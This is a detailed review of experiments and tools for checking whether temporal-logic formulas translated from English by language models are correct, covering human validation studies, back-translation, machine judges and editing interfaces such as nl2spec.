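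After each case, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They were, on average, slightly more confident when they were right (effect size 0.09). The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident overall, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. With so few experts, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Even so, a team couldn't safely use an expert's confidence to decide which approvals need a second review.

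Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods rarely check specifications by hand and more often use them for other purposes, such as learning a system's properties. In Vinter's experiments with Z, years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did, and short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Siu and colleagues suspect that practice in breaking rules may be more useful for validation than practice in writing them. They suggest borrowing from the training of auditors and quality inspectors.

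### Formula, indented text or decision tree?

Each participant saw specifications in three formats: raw STL formulas, English text with one proposition per line and indentation to show nesting, and decision trees, which are diagrams that branch at each proposition. Machine learning researchers often describe decision trees as inherently interpretable, and some programs that learn STL formulas from data present their results as decision trees.

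The format had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants nevertheless tended to prefer the text, and several said it helped to see the meaning of the symbols spelled out. They disagreed most about the trees, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest. The differences in ratings were small, but they suggest that asking users which format they like is a poor way to choose one.

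If unfamiliar symbols had been the main problem, the text should have helped considerably. In this style, the made-up specification would read roughly as follows:

- At some step from 0 to 20, blue is at the flag, and
- at some step from 0 to 30, blue is at home, and
- at every step from 0 to 30, blue is not near red.

Every line is easy to understand, but the reader still has to notice that blue starts at home. The English is a faithful translation of the formula, so it has the same gap.

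A small advantage for one format could have gone undetected, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the formats are equally good. The experiment also tested only a literal, line-by-line rendering, so we can't tell from it how people respond to the more fluent explanations that language models write.

### Does it help to draw example plans?

Students tend to learn more when they do something with the material than when they only read it. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether this approach, called active learning, would improve validation. Siu was among the researchers, so this is a follow-up by the same laboratory, not an independent check.

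The 55 participants, again mostly from the general public, played a simpler game. A blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each person judged ten specifications and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

A control group only had to give an answer, while two other groups also had to support theirs by drawing routes on the grid. They had to draw three routes that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked each route and rejected those that violated the specification. The other group got no feedback.

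| Group | Participants (of whom gave up) | Accuracy | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 17 (4) | 62% ± 13% | 20 |
| Routes without feedback | 18 (3) | 66% ± 16% | 36 |
| Routes with feedback | 16 (1) | 67% ± 16% | 40 |

The remaining four participants thought aloud while they worked, and the researchers analysed them separately. The accuracy and time figures exclude participants who gave up. All three groups scored significantly above the 50% expected from guessing, with no significant difference between them. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time taken.

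The experiment was too small to show that drawing is useless. A rough calculation from the table suggests that drawing with feedback could have lowered accuracy by as much as about 6 points or raised it by as much as about 16. The scoring also put the feedback group at a disadvantage, because participants who couldn't produce a suitable route could guess, and the researchers counted every such guess as wrong. This happened on eight of 160 questions. The researchers also excluded more people for giving up from the control group than from the feedback group, which probably raised the control group's average by removing its least engaged members.

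Feedback seemed to make the task less unpleasant. Fourteen participants said afterwards that the task was confusing or frustrating, and one called it "mind boggling". Of the fourteen, eight had drawn routes without feedback, five were in the control group, and only one had received feedback.

### Why correct drawings didn't expose bad specifications

Participants who received no feedback drew routes that violated the specification 34% of the time, although the instructions asked for routes that satisfied it. Some participants miscounted a time limit by one step, others ignored parts of the specification, and some submitted routes too short to be meaningful. In the feedback group, the software rejected 108 of 506 routes, or 21%.

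People who drew correct routes understood at least part of what the specification required. But on invalid specifications, people were more likely to draw a route that satisfied the specification when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly.

The rules of the experiment help to explain this. An invalid specification can allow many winning routes as well as losing ones, so a participant can draw three correct winning routes, meet the requirement for answering "valid", and still be wrong. For the made-up capture-the-flag specification, they could draw three different ways of fetching the flag and bringing it home, and drawing a fourth would not help them notice that blue may also stay at the flag. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing may focus people's attention on one part of what the specification allows.

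Three routes are also a tiny sample. If an agent can move in four directions or wait at each step, there are 5³⁰ possible sequences of 30 steps, or nearly 10²¹. Even a specification that rules out almost all of them leaves far too many to draw.

The result also casts doubt on some of the correct answers, because a participant who correctly called a specification invalid may have supported this with a losing route that the specification forbids. Such a participant misidentified the fault, and an engineer who received their example would look for the problem in the wrong place. The 66% accuracy of the group without feedback therefore probably overstates how well its members understood the specifications.

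On valid specifications, correct answers were more likely to come with routes that satisfied the specification. The task itself partly produces this link, so it isn't clear evidence that understanding leads to better judgement. A valid specification allows no losing routes, so anyone who wrongly called one invalid had to draw a route that either violated it or didn't lose.

One participant described a better way to search: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If it couldn't get tagged, the participant checked whether it could lose the other way, by not reaching the target in time. This is a direct search for bad behaviour, whereas drawing three winning routes only confirms that good behaviour is possible.

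Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. They also suggest that software could look for borderline cases using STL's robustness measure. For the condition d > 100, robustness is d − 100, so a trace with a small positive value only just satisfies it. Showing reviewers a varied set of such traces might reveal behaviour they hadn't considered. But users won't necessarily object to a trace that barely satisfies the formula, and a trace with a serious fault can satisfy it by a wide margin.

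### The follow-up did not confirm the affirmation bias

In the 2024 experiment, participants were not significantly more accurate on valid specifications than on invalid ones. This could be because the experiment was smaller, with about 430 judgements analysed, compared with 1,860 in 2023. The two experiments also gave participants different answer options, and most participants in the second had to justify their answers with drawings, which may have weakened any habit of saying "valid". Still, the evidence for affirmation bias in the validation of STL comes from one experiment, so the size of the effect is not yet established.

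Familiarity with formal methods didn't significantly predict accuracy in 2024 either, but only seven participants rated their familiarity above three out of five. The results on confidence were more consistent with those of 2023. None of the three groups was significantly more confident when right. Hurley and colleagues also found that people with more experience of science and engineering were more confident, especially on questions they got wrong (a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.32 on questions they got right).

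It is also hard to predict which specifications will mislead people. Only 32% of answers to the hardest question were correct, well below the 50% expected from guessing. That question contained a negation, but participants did about as well as usual on other questions with negations that were neither longer nor more deeply nested.

### Why 45% and 65% can't be compared directly

Overall accuracy was 45% in the 2023 experiment and 65% in the 2024 follow-up, but these scores are not directly comparable. The 2023 experiment offered three answers and the follow-up only two, so random guessing would score about 33% in the first and 50% in the second. Participants in 2023 got about 18% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and those in 2024 about 30%.

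Even the adjusted figures don't show that people had become better at validation. The 2024 researchers used a different game, introduced it with videos and interactive exercises, and left out the eight people who gave up. Their specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols, which should have made the task harder. Any of these differences could have affected the scores.

Hurley and colleagues conclude that 60% to 70% accuracy would be unacceptable for most real uses of automation. This seems right for a reviewer working alone on a robot that could hurt someone.

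### How far do the results apply to generated formulas?

The experiments probably understate how well trained reviewers would do. Most participants were novices, none had practised the task, and each experiment lasted only one session. The benefits of active learning often appear over a whole course, so one session may have been too short for drawing to help. Participants also earned money for right answers but lost nothing for approving a dangerous specification, whereas a reviewer at work could lose their job over such a mistake.

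In other respects the task was easier than real work. The worlds were small grids with opponents that never moved, and everyone knew exactly what counted as winning. The researchers needed a precise goal to score the answers, but given that goal, a program could have checked the specifications instead of people. Human validation matters most when nobody has written the goal down precisely, for example when a robot should "watch out for nearby cyclists".

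Neither experiment used specifications written by a language model. Someone reviewing a generated formula also usually has an English instruction to compare it with, and often wrote it themselves. They may notice a deadline of 120 seconds where they asked for 60 without thinking about every possible trace. A missing "always" or a condition that is already true at the start would be harder to spot, and these are closer to the faults that the experiments tested. The 45% and 65% figures therefore don't show how often reviewers judge generated formulas correctly. According to MIT News, the 2023 team did not try to tie its results directly to human performance in real robot validation.

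As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique of either experiment. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) reports a user study with 280 sessions, but in its method people judge whether an English restatement of a formula matches what they meant, which is a different task. Newcomb and Ochoa likewise propose adding short explanations and timelines to generated formulas, so that untrained people can compare the formulas with the original requirement.

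Siu and colleagues suggested two changes to the task. Reviewers could choose which of several specifications is valid, so that they can't just approve the one in front of them. Or they could see example behaviours beside the specification. The follow-up tested neither change, since its participants had to invent their own examples. It also dropped the English format. Hurley and colleagues explain that specifications in ordinary language had led readers in Vinter and Loomes's experiments to rely on everyday shortcuts instead of logic.

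## Does translating the formula back into English help reviewers or mislead them?

Several translation tools turn the generated formula back into English so that people who can't read temporal logic can check it. The reviewer compares this back-translation with the original instruction and approves the formula if the two agree. This check works only if the English describes the formula accurately and the reviewer doesn't read more into it than it contains.

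### Three ways to write the English

In the simplest method, a program replaces each operator with a fixed phrase. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses "always" for G, "eventually" for F, "in the next state" for X and "until" for U. Its rules turn G(request → F grant) into "always, if request, then eventually, grant".

Such rules give a formula the same English every time, and they can't leave out a condition or invent one. But they can lose the formula's structure. As printed, they contain no brackets, so F(p ∧ q) and (F p) ∧ q both become "eventually, p and q". F(p ∧ q) requires p and q to be true at the same moment, while (F p) ∧ q requires q now and p now or later. Quansah and Bonnah report translating 15 million formulas into this English and back without loss, so their program presumably keeps the brackets that the printed rules omit.

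Reviewers need those brackets too. Quansah and Bonnah analysed 100 of their system's wrong formulas that had passed its automatic checks. Of these, 41% had a scope error, and in 28% the system had confused U with a related operator such as weak until. English without brackets can hide a scope error, and the word "until" alone can hide the use of the wrong operator.

Another method is to train a translation model on pairs of formulas and sentences, as Cherukuri, Ferrari and Spoletini (2022) did with a small neural network in *Towards Explainable Formal Methods*. One of them translated 54 formulas into English and a second checked the translations. They then swapped the letters in the formulas to produce 12,192 examples. No formula had one temporal operator inside another, so the network was not trained to translate even a simple nested formula such as G(request → F grant).

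The handwritten English translations were more careful than a list of set phrases, and they addressed two of the most common misreadings of LTL. The translation of G(a → b) added in brackets that a doesn't need to hold for the formula to be true. The translation of U stated that the right-hand side has to hold at some moment, now or later.

The network's output averaged 93.53% on BLEU, which measures how much the wording of a translation overlaps with a reference. Overlap is a poor guide to faithfulness. The network's translation of (c ∧ q) U o scored 94% even though it had "u" in place of "o" and so described the wrong proposition. For (c U q) ∧ (o U q), the network wrote a fluent sentence about the first half and left out the second. That translation scored only 35.9%, but a reviewer doesn't see the score. The test formulas also had the same shapes as the training formulas and differed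 only in their letters, so the average is weak evidence of how the network would handle new shapes.

The obvious way to translate a formula into English today is to prompt a general language model. It can translate nested formulas without special training and use the vocabulary of the domain, but nothing guarantees that the translation is accurate. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate Texas statutes into first-order logic and back. Exceptions were a recurring problem. The models could turn a rule that suspends a duty into a positive statement, and translating that statement into logic again reversed the meaning.

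| Method | Faithfulness | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Nothing dropped or added, provided the brackets survive | Stilted, and hard to follow once operators nest |
| Trained model | Can drop or change parts, especially in unfamiliar formulas | As good as the sentences it learned from |
| Prompted language model | Can drop, add or "correct" parts, and may vary between runs | Usually the most natural |

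The readability column is a judgement, because none of these papers reports measurements of how well reviewers understood the English. Quansah and Bonnah write that human evaluation confirmed that their explanations were fluent and accurate, but they do not report the participants, procedure or results.

Their system also combines two of the methods. Fixed rules first produce the stilted English, and a neural model then rewrites it using the definitions of the propositions. The rewritten text is easier to read but loses the guarantee that the rules provided. Showing both versions side by side would let a reviewer notice when the fluent one is missing a clause.

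### A faithful sentence that hides the fault

Even a perfectly faithful back-translation can mislead. Take F(r ∧ X G ¬r), one of the wrong formulas for "the red light is on in exactly one state". A natural translation is:

"At some point the red light is on, and after that it never comes on again."

The formula requires only a last red state, so it allows earlier flashes, and so does this sentence. Most people would still take the sentence to describe a single flash, because anyone describing a light that had flashed several times would normally mention it.

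The sentence could also lead a reviewer to make the opposite mistake, believing that the formula allows a trace it forbids. A light that comes on and stays on forever "never comes on again" in the sense that nobody switches it on a second time, but the formula forbids that trace.

Making the English more literal doesn't help. Under the fixed rules above, the formula becomes "eventually, r and in the next state, always, not r". This is harder to read and gives no more information about earlier states, because the fault is a missing requirement. To expose it, the English has to cover the whole trace and mention the parts that the formula leaves open.

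| Formula | Fluent English | Clumsier English that covers the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r) (correct) | The red light stays off until it comes on, and after that it never comes on again. | There is a state in which red is on. Red is off in every earlier state and in every later state. |
| F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | At some point the red light is on, and after that it never comes on again. | There is a state in which red is on. Red is off in every later state. In earlier states, red may be on or off. |
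| G(r → X G ¬r) | Once the red light has been on, it never comes on again. | If red is on in some state, it is off in every later state. Red may also never be on at all. |

All three fluent sentences could pass for "exactly once". In the clumsier column, the last sentence of each wrong version gives the fault away.

Such sentences are hard to generate automatically. No operator in F(r ∧ X G ¬r) corresponds to the remark about earlier states, so a program that translates operator by operator will never produce it. Cherukuri and colleagues got the equivalent remark about implications by writing it into their training sentences. A language model could add such remarks if prompted, but it would have to work out what the formula allows, which is harder than translating it and could introduce new mistakes. A long specification would also produce many such remarks, and reviewers might stop reading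 them.

### When the instruction and the back-translation are ambiguous in the same way

Andresel and colleagues' example "every request is followed by a grant" does not specify when the grant must come, and each possible timing has its own formula. A back-translator could translate all of these formulas into that same sentence, in which case the reviewer would see an exact match with the instruction whichever formula the model had chosen.

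"Until" causes the same problem. Suppose someone writes "keep the red light on until the green light comes on" and doesn't mind if green never comes on. The model writes r U g, which requires green to come on at some point, and the back-translation reads "the red light is on until the green light comes on". Reviewers who see only this English can't tell that the formula adds a requirement. Even reviewers who see the formula could easily miss it, since many people in the surveys by Greenman and colleagues read U as weak until.

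A better back-translation here would be "the green light comes on at some point, and the red light is on in every state before that". It avoids the word that caused the confusion, so it prompts reviewers to consider whether the green light has to come on. A back-translation is generally most useful where it departs from the instruction's wording, because one that repeats the wording may reassure reviewers while testing very little.

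### When the model repeats the instruction

A language model that has the original instruction in its prompt may describe what the formula was supposed to mean rather than what it actually means. For example, it could easily explain the faulty parking lot formula, F street_5 ∧ ¬parking_lot_2, as "the robot eventually reaches street 5 and never enters parking lot 2". The word "never" would come from the instruction, since the formula has no G.

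Newcomb and Ochoa's setup had this risk because their prompt asked each model for a formula and, in the same answer, a brief explanation linking phrases of the requirement to parts of the formula. They wanted the explanations partly to help their own evaluation when a formula's intended meaning was unclear from its symbols. Such an explanation is good evidence of the intended meaning but much weaker evidence that the formula expresses it.

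The remedy is to translate the formula blind, in a separate request that includes the definitions of its propositions but not the original instruction. The model then can't copy the instruction directly, though the propositions' names can still reveal some of the intended meaning. The model may also replace an unusual meaning with a more common one. Given r → X X X r, it might write "whenever red is on, it is on again three states later", adding a G ("always") that the formula lacks, as people also tend to do.

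Blind translation doesn't protect against making the same error in both directions either. If a model treats U as weak until both when it writes the formula and when it translates the formula back, the mistakes cancel out and the English matches the instruction exactly.

### SCP-NL2TL: a machine compares the two sentences

A second language model can compare a back-translation with the original instruction. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that accepts or withholds each generated formula. The system works with any translator because it needs only the instruction and the translator's output.

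1. A filter measures how much the instruction resembles a set of familiar ones and turns away those that are too unusual.
2. The translator produces a formula.
3. GPT-5.2 translates the formula back into English. Its prompt contains no instruction from the user, requires it to state every time interval exactly, and tells it not to add or drop conditions.
4. GPT-5.4 compares the back-translation with the instruction and gives marks out of 100 for logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning. The average determines a doubt score from 0 to 1.
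5. The translator repeats its work five times. The more the five formulas differ in meaning, the higher a second doubt score.
6. The system averages the two scores and accepts the formula if the result is below a threshold.

In one of the paper's examples, the instruction says that if p holds, q must hold, and adds that "this scenario has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". The translator wrote G[3,12](p → q), and the back-translation correctly stated that between 3 and 12 time units from now, q must hold if p does. As the judge, GPT-5.4 gave 95 for logical structure but only 40 for time constraints, and the system withheld the formula. The reference formula was G(p → G[3,12] q), which requires q to hold from 3 to 12 time units after any moment when p holds.

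The example also shows a limit of the method. "This scenario" could refer to the whole if-then statement, in which case the withheld formula is a reasonable translation. Only the person who wrote the instruction can say which meaning was intended. The benchmark contains 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas, and reviewers cannot reliably choose between them using a score based only on the instruction and the formula.

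### What the accuracy guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues set the threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses translations already marked right or wrong. If n is the number of marked translations, and R(τ) is the share of all n that are both wrong and below a threshold τ, the method picks the highest τ for which

(n / (n + 1)) · R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here α is the risk budget, the largest acceptable rate of errors that get through. The added 1/(n + 1) allows for the next instruction, whose outcome is unknown. The guarantee holds only on average, and only if new instructions resemble the marked ones. If no threshold meets the budget, the system withholds everything.

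The team tested the system on STL, LTL and SpaTiaL, a logic that adds spatial relations such as one object being inside another. Each quality score in the table is the chance that a wrong translation gets a higher doubt score than a correct one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| | STL | SpaTiaL | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | GPT-5.2 with 20 examples | Llama 3 (8B), trained for the task | GPT-5.2 with 20 examples |
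| Wrong translations, by level of difficulty | 42–55% | 4–31% | 50–65% |
| Quality of back-translation score | 0.634 | 0.871 | 0.693 |
| Quality of a judge without back-translation | 0.630 | 0.892 | 0.651 |
| Quality of repeated-translation score | 0.655 | 0.867 | 0.606 |
| Quality of the two doubt scores combined | 0.706 | 0.920 | 0.712 |
| Share accepted with a 10% risk budget | 34.7% | 88.9% | 0% |

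The 10% budget limits the share of *all* instructions that lead to an accepted wrong formula, not the share of accepted formulas that are wrong. The system accepted about 35% of the STL formulas, so up to 29% of those could be wrong without exceeding the budget. On the hardest SpaTiaL instructions, for which the paper gives the actual rate, the system withheld about 23% of the formulas and accepted wrong ones for 8.8% of all instructions. About 11% of the accepted formulas were therefore wrong, compared with 31% without the system. That is a useful improvement, but the error rate is still too high to run a dangerous robot on such formulas without further checks.

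Back-translation didn't consistently help machine judges. Without it, a judge did about equally well on STL, slightly better on SpaTiaL and somewhat worse on LTL. These judges can read formulas, so people who can't may still benefit from the English.

Combining back-translation with repeated translation helped more, because the two scores catch different errors. On STL, 78% of the translations that varied between attempts were wrong. Of those that stayed the same, 37.5% were still wrong, and only back-translation could help find these errors, with a quality of just 0.600.

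The results were weakest for the shortest LTL instructions, where the back-translation score had a quality of 0.558, little better than chance. The formulas for these instructions had at most two propositions, and nearly all the errors were confused operators (52.9%) or wrong nesting (41.9%). Wang and colleagues explain that with so few operators, either arrangement reads plausibly. The fluent sentences about the red light fail for much the same reason.

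The guarantee also weakened when the instructions changed. With a budget of 10%, a threshold set on the hardest STL instructions let through errors on 15.1% of the medium ones. The filter for unusual instructions made no difference in that case, though it reduced errors in most of the other mismatched cases.

GPT-5.2 was the translator for STL and LTL. Schön and colleagues report much better figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, though on different instructions. If the translator produced fewer wrong formulas, the system could accept far more formulas under the same budget, but it would not necessarily get better at recognising the wrong ones that remain.

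### What a machine judge can and cannot replace

Research on translation into other formal languages shows how a match between the original and retranslated formulas differs in value from a mismatch. Amrollahi and colleagues translated 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent, so no model had to judge whether two sentences meant the same. The formulas matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the kind of rule. After a loop that looked for the faulty step and repaired it, the best combination of models reached 95%.

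Agreement was fairly good evidence of a faithful translation. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the solver's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor flaw. But of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor flaws. In those eight cases, the meaning must have changed in the back-translation or in the second translation into logic. These are only rough indications, because the sample was small and the only judge was on the research team.

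The check also can't detect an error repeated on both trips. If the first translation drops a condition, the back-translation will leave it out too, and the second formula will match the first. Amrollahi and colleagues ran a separate language model that compares the meanings of sentences, and it flagged about 16% of the rules that had passed. Some of those flags were probably false, since legal text is difficult for such a model. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which deals with statements about program code, cautions that round trips are not always a reliable sign of a correct translation. Its method checks coverage clause by clause in both directions. That should make a missing condition harder to overlook than in an average of four marks, where full marks for three aspects can offset a serious fault in the fourth.

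False alarms become a bigger problem as translators improve. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) evaluates translations of mathematics into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Its machine judge agreed with people 91.5% of the time in an independent audit. But when GPT-5.2 graded two models released after it, a further review classified only four of GPT-5.2's 54 rejections as translation errors. The same would happen with temporal logic. Suppose 3% of formulas are wrong, roughly the rate for the best model on Schön and colleagues' rover commands, and a judge catches all of them but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. More than half of its rejections would be false alarms, and reviewers could learn to dismiss them.

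A machine judge can therefore do some of the sorting. It can compare thousands of back-translations with their instructions, detect errors such as a 60-second deadline that has become 120, and send doubtful cases to a person. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and its error rate can be measured in advance, though someone must first carefully review a few hundred translations to establish which are correct.

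A machine judge can't check whether the instruction matches what the user wanted. It should give F safe full marks as a translation of "The system shall eventually reach a safe state", even if the user meant G F safe. A person who reads the back-translation might realise that the instruction was badly phrased, but they lose that opportunity if the machine approves the match and they never see it.

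### No direct test of over-trust

Fluent English might make reviewers too ready to approve a formula, but nobody appears to have tested this directly for temporal logic as of October 2026. The most similar task is in Ye and Yin's user study, where people judged English restatements of formulas. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, people tended to prefer indented English to formulas but judged specifications no more accurately with it, so the fact that reviewers like an explanation is not evidence that it helps them.

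In 2022, Cherukuri and colleagues planned a controlled experiment in which students would receive formulas and pick the traces that satisfied them. Half the students would also see generated explanations and diagrams. Comparing the two groups would show whether explanations improve understanding. To measure over-trust, researchers would also have to include wrong or misleading explanations and count how often people accept the formula anyway.

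*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) has a design that researchers could adapt. Each of the 125 students in the analysis saw one of four explanation formats and reviewed ten worked solutions to school maths problems, some with planted errors. For temporal logic, the planted errors could be a missing G or a wrong deadline. One group could see the formula alone, another a stilted back-translation and a third a fluent one. The share of wrong formulas each group approved would measure over-trust, and the share of correct formulas it rejected would show whether a format merely made people more suspicious.

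### Evidence from database queries

The closest experiments with a formal language concern SQL, the standard language for database queries, where a model also translates an English question into code that many users can't read. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) reports a study in which 26 people, nine of them SQL novices, repaired faulty generated queries. Each person worked under all four conditions and completed an average of 22 queries in 45 minutes.

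| Support | Queries repaired correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None (edit the SQL and check its results) | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step English explanations with intermediate results | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Conversation with the system | 53% | 129 seconds |

Neither accuracy (p = 0.82) nor overall time differed significantly. On hard queries, the success rate was 36% with English explanations and 21% without support, but that difference wasn't significant either. On easy queries, people were fastest when they edited the SQL directly.

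The researchers counted a query under "none" if participants ignored the support they had received. People may well have ignored it mostly when they found a query easy, which would make the unsupported condition look better than it was.

The result is a reason not to assume that English explanations help, but it doesn't measure over-trust. Every query in the study was wrong and participants had to repair it, so they never had to decide whether to accept one, as a reviewer of formulas does. They could also run a query and check its output, which a reviewer who sees only a formula and its back-translation can't do.

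*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) reports more favourable results. It presents STEPS, a system that explains a query one step at a time, lets the user correct the English, and then updates the query. In a user study, STEPS did better than three other interactive tools, but real users did worse than a simulated user who always found the wrong step and described the correction accurately.

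Both findings can be true because STEPS users don't have to write SQL, whereas reading an explanation and then repairing the code by hand brought no measurable benefit. STEPS may therefore help more by making repairs easier than by improving detection. The gap between real and perfect users is the most relevant result for back-translations, since it suggests that people don't always find or fix the wrong step even when they can read it in English. Finding the fault is probably harder in temporal logic, because it may lie in something the sentence leaves out.

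### Longer explanations and confidence

Evidence about confidence comes from a study of ordinary question answering, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025). Participants judged how likely a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. With the model's default explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

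This directly demonstrates over-trust, but only part of it applies to reviewing formulas. People who don't know the answer to a factual question must rely mostly on the explanation, whereas a formula's reviewer usually knows what the instruction was meant to say and can compare the back-translation with it. The finding applies more closely to explanations that argue for a formula's correctness, such as those that link each phrase of a requirement to an operator. It also poses a problem for the clumsier English recommended above, which is longer than the fluent version and might raise reviewers' confidence through length alone, although a sentence such as "in earlier states, red may be on or off" at least gives them something to object to.

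The change of wording that helped in that experiment is also possible here. A tool could show a doubt score like the one in SCP-NL2TL beside the back-translation, or phrase the back-translation more tentatively when repeated translations disagree. But if the scores distinguish right from wrong formulas as weakly as they did for STL, this could also give reviewers false confidence in formulas that happen to score well.

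### Making reviewers think before they see the explanation

In other settings, researchers have tested a remedy called cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes people think for themselves before they can accept a machine's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three versions in an experiment with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. In one version, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's. In another, they had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they asked.

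Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing only a suggestion and an explanation, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chooses its review interface by user satisfaction could end up with one of the less effective designs.

A formula-review tool could ask a few questions about the instruction before showing the back-translation. In the running example, these might be "May the red light be on more than once?" and "Is it acceptable if the red light never comes on?" A reviewer who has just answered no to both is more likely to notice that the back-translation allows one of these possibilities. The tool has to choose questions that matter, though. A general request to think carefully wouldn't draw attention to earlier states.

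No one seems to have tried this with temporal logic, and there is some reason to expect it to help less there than in the meal experiment. In the meal task, people who stopped to think had a reasonable chance of seeing that the suggestion was wrong. Hurley and colleagues' drawing task also made people think, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and many of the routes revealed nothing about the fault.

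## How do explanations of sub-formulas and editing tools work?

A back-translation describes the whole formula, so a reviewer who notices a mistake must still work out which part to change. Some tools instead pair each phrase of the instruction with the sub-formula that translates it. The reviewer can then check one pair at a time and correct the faulty one.

### nl2spec: a list of phrases that the user can edit

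Cosler and colleagues built nl2spec, the best-known tool of this kind, in 2023. It works in a loop:

1. The user types an instruction and may add translations of some of its phrases.
2. The tool sends both to a language model, along with the meanings of the operators and two worked examples. The model returns an explanation, a list of phrases with their sub-formulas, and the whole formula.
3. The tool repeats the request (three times in the experiments) and scores each pair by how many of the answers agree on it. It selects the pair with the highest score and offers the alternatives in a drop-down menu.
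4. The user edits, adds or deletes pairs.
5. The tool sends the instruction again with the corrected pairs, and the model writes a new formula. The loop ends when the user approves one.

One of the paper's examples is the instruction "whenever a holds, b holds as well". The model translates it as G(a ∧ b), which requires both a and b in every state and so forbids a trace in which a never holds. The user corrects the translation of "b holds as well" to "→ b". The tool sends the instruction again with the phrase and its corrected translation, and the model returns G(a → b).

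The edit is only two symbols long, but the user has to know that "and" is wrong here and that an arrow is right. The fragment "→ b" also isn't a formula on its own, so the user relies on the model to insert it in the right place.

The agreement score is a limited guide to whether a formula is correct. With three answers it can take only a few values, and a mistake the model makes every time gets the highest score. Newcomb and Ochoa measured how often two of a model's five formulas for the same requirement had the same form. GPT 5.2, the most accurate of their six models on a single attempt, was the least consistent, at 0.37. Claude Opus 4.5 was less accurate but scored 0.62. Some of GPT 5.2's formulas differed in form but had the same meaning, so a vote that compares only written forms would treat some correct translations as doubtful.

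### What editing achieved, and who did it

Cosler and colleagues tested the tool on their 36 difficult sentences from experts. Editing raised the number of correct translations considerably:

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after editing | Wrong formulas repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 16 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 15 of 20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 of 36 | 21 of 36 | 9 of 24 |

The 15 repairs with Codex took 1.86 rounds on average and never more than three. The difference between the two models suggests that a good edit works only if the model can use it.

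The five experts only supplied the sentences, each with a reference formula. The researchers did the editing, and they could check the reference formulas to know when to stop. The paper's conclusion refers to a user study that showed the tool to be efficient, but that study consisted of collecting the sentences. The 86% accuracy after editing therefore shows what someone who knows both the logic and the right answer can achieve, not whether a reviewer would notice that a formula needed editing.

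Knowing the intended formula must have helped the expert correct the model's translation of "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps". The model wrote G(a → X X b), but the expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires b in the same state as a or in the next one. Other readers might well have taken the sentence to require b in both of the following states, and would have edited the formula differently.

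Another of the paper's examples shows how hard formulas are to compare by eye. For "a holds until b holds or always a holds", the expert wrote (a U b) ∨ G a and the model wrote a U (b ∨ G a). These are equivalent, since both require a to hold until b does, or forever if b never does. Cosler and colleagues present the model's version as an error in the order of operations and repair it by adding brackets around a U b. The edit didn't change the formula's meaning, so if the researchers counted this sentence among the 20 failures, the benefit of editing is slightly overstated.

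Some of the five sentences that editing couldn't fix may have had faulty reference formulas. The full version of the paper by Cosler and colleagues lists them. One is "not a holds at most two timestamps", with the reference ¬G ¬(a ∧ X a), which requires a to hold in two consecutive states at some point but puts no limit on how long a may be false. The same formula is the reference for another sentence, which Andresel and colleagues found incomprehensible. For "a releases b", the printed reference has ¬a where the standard definition of "release" has a.

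### Correct parts can make a wrong whole

In nl2spec, the model writes the whole formula anew in each round, and nothing forces it to combine the parts correctly. One of the worked examples in the tool's own prompt illustrates the problem. The sentence is "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g", and the list pairs its phrases with symbols:

| Phrase | Translation |
|---|---|
| "Request r" | r |
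| "grant g" | g |
| "every" | G |
| "eventually" | F |
| "followed by" | → |

Each row is reasonable. The prompt then gives the formula as G r → F g, without brackets. By the usual convention, G applies only to what immediately follows it, so this means (G r) → (F g), or "if there is a request in every state, a grant comes at some point." The correct formula is G(r → F g). If the system receives a single request and never grants it, the trace violates the correct formula but satisfies the unbracketed one, because r isn't true in every state. A reviewer could approve all five rows and still accept the wrong formula, since no row shows where the brackets go.

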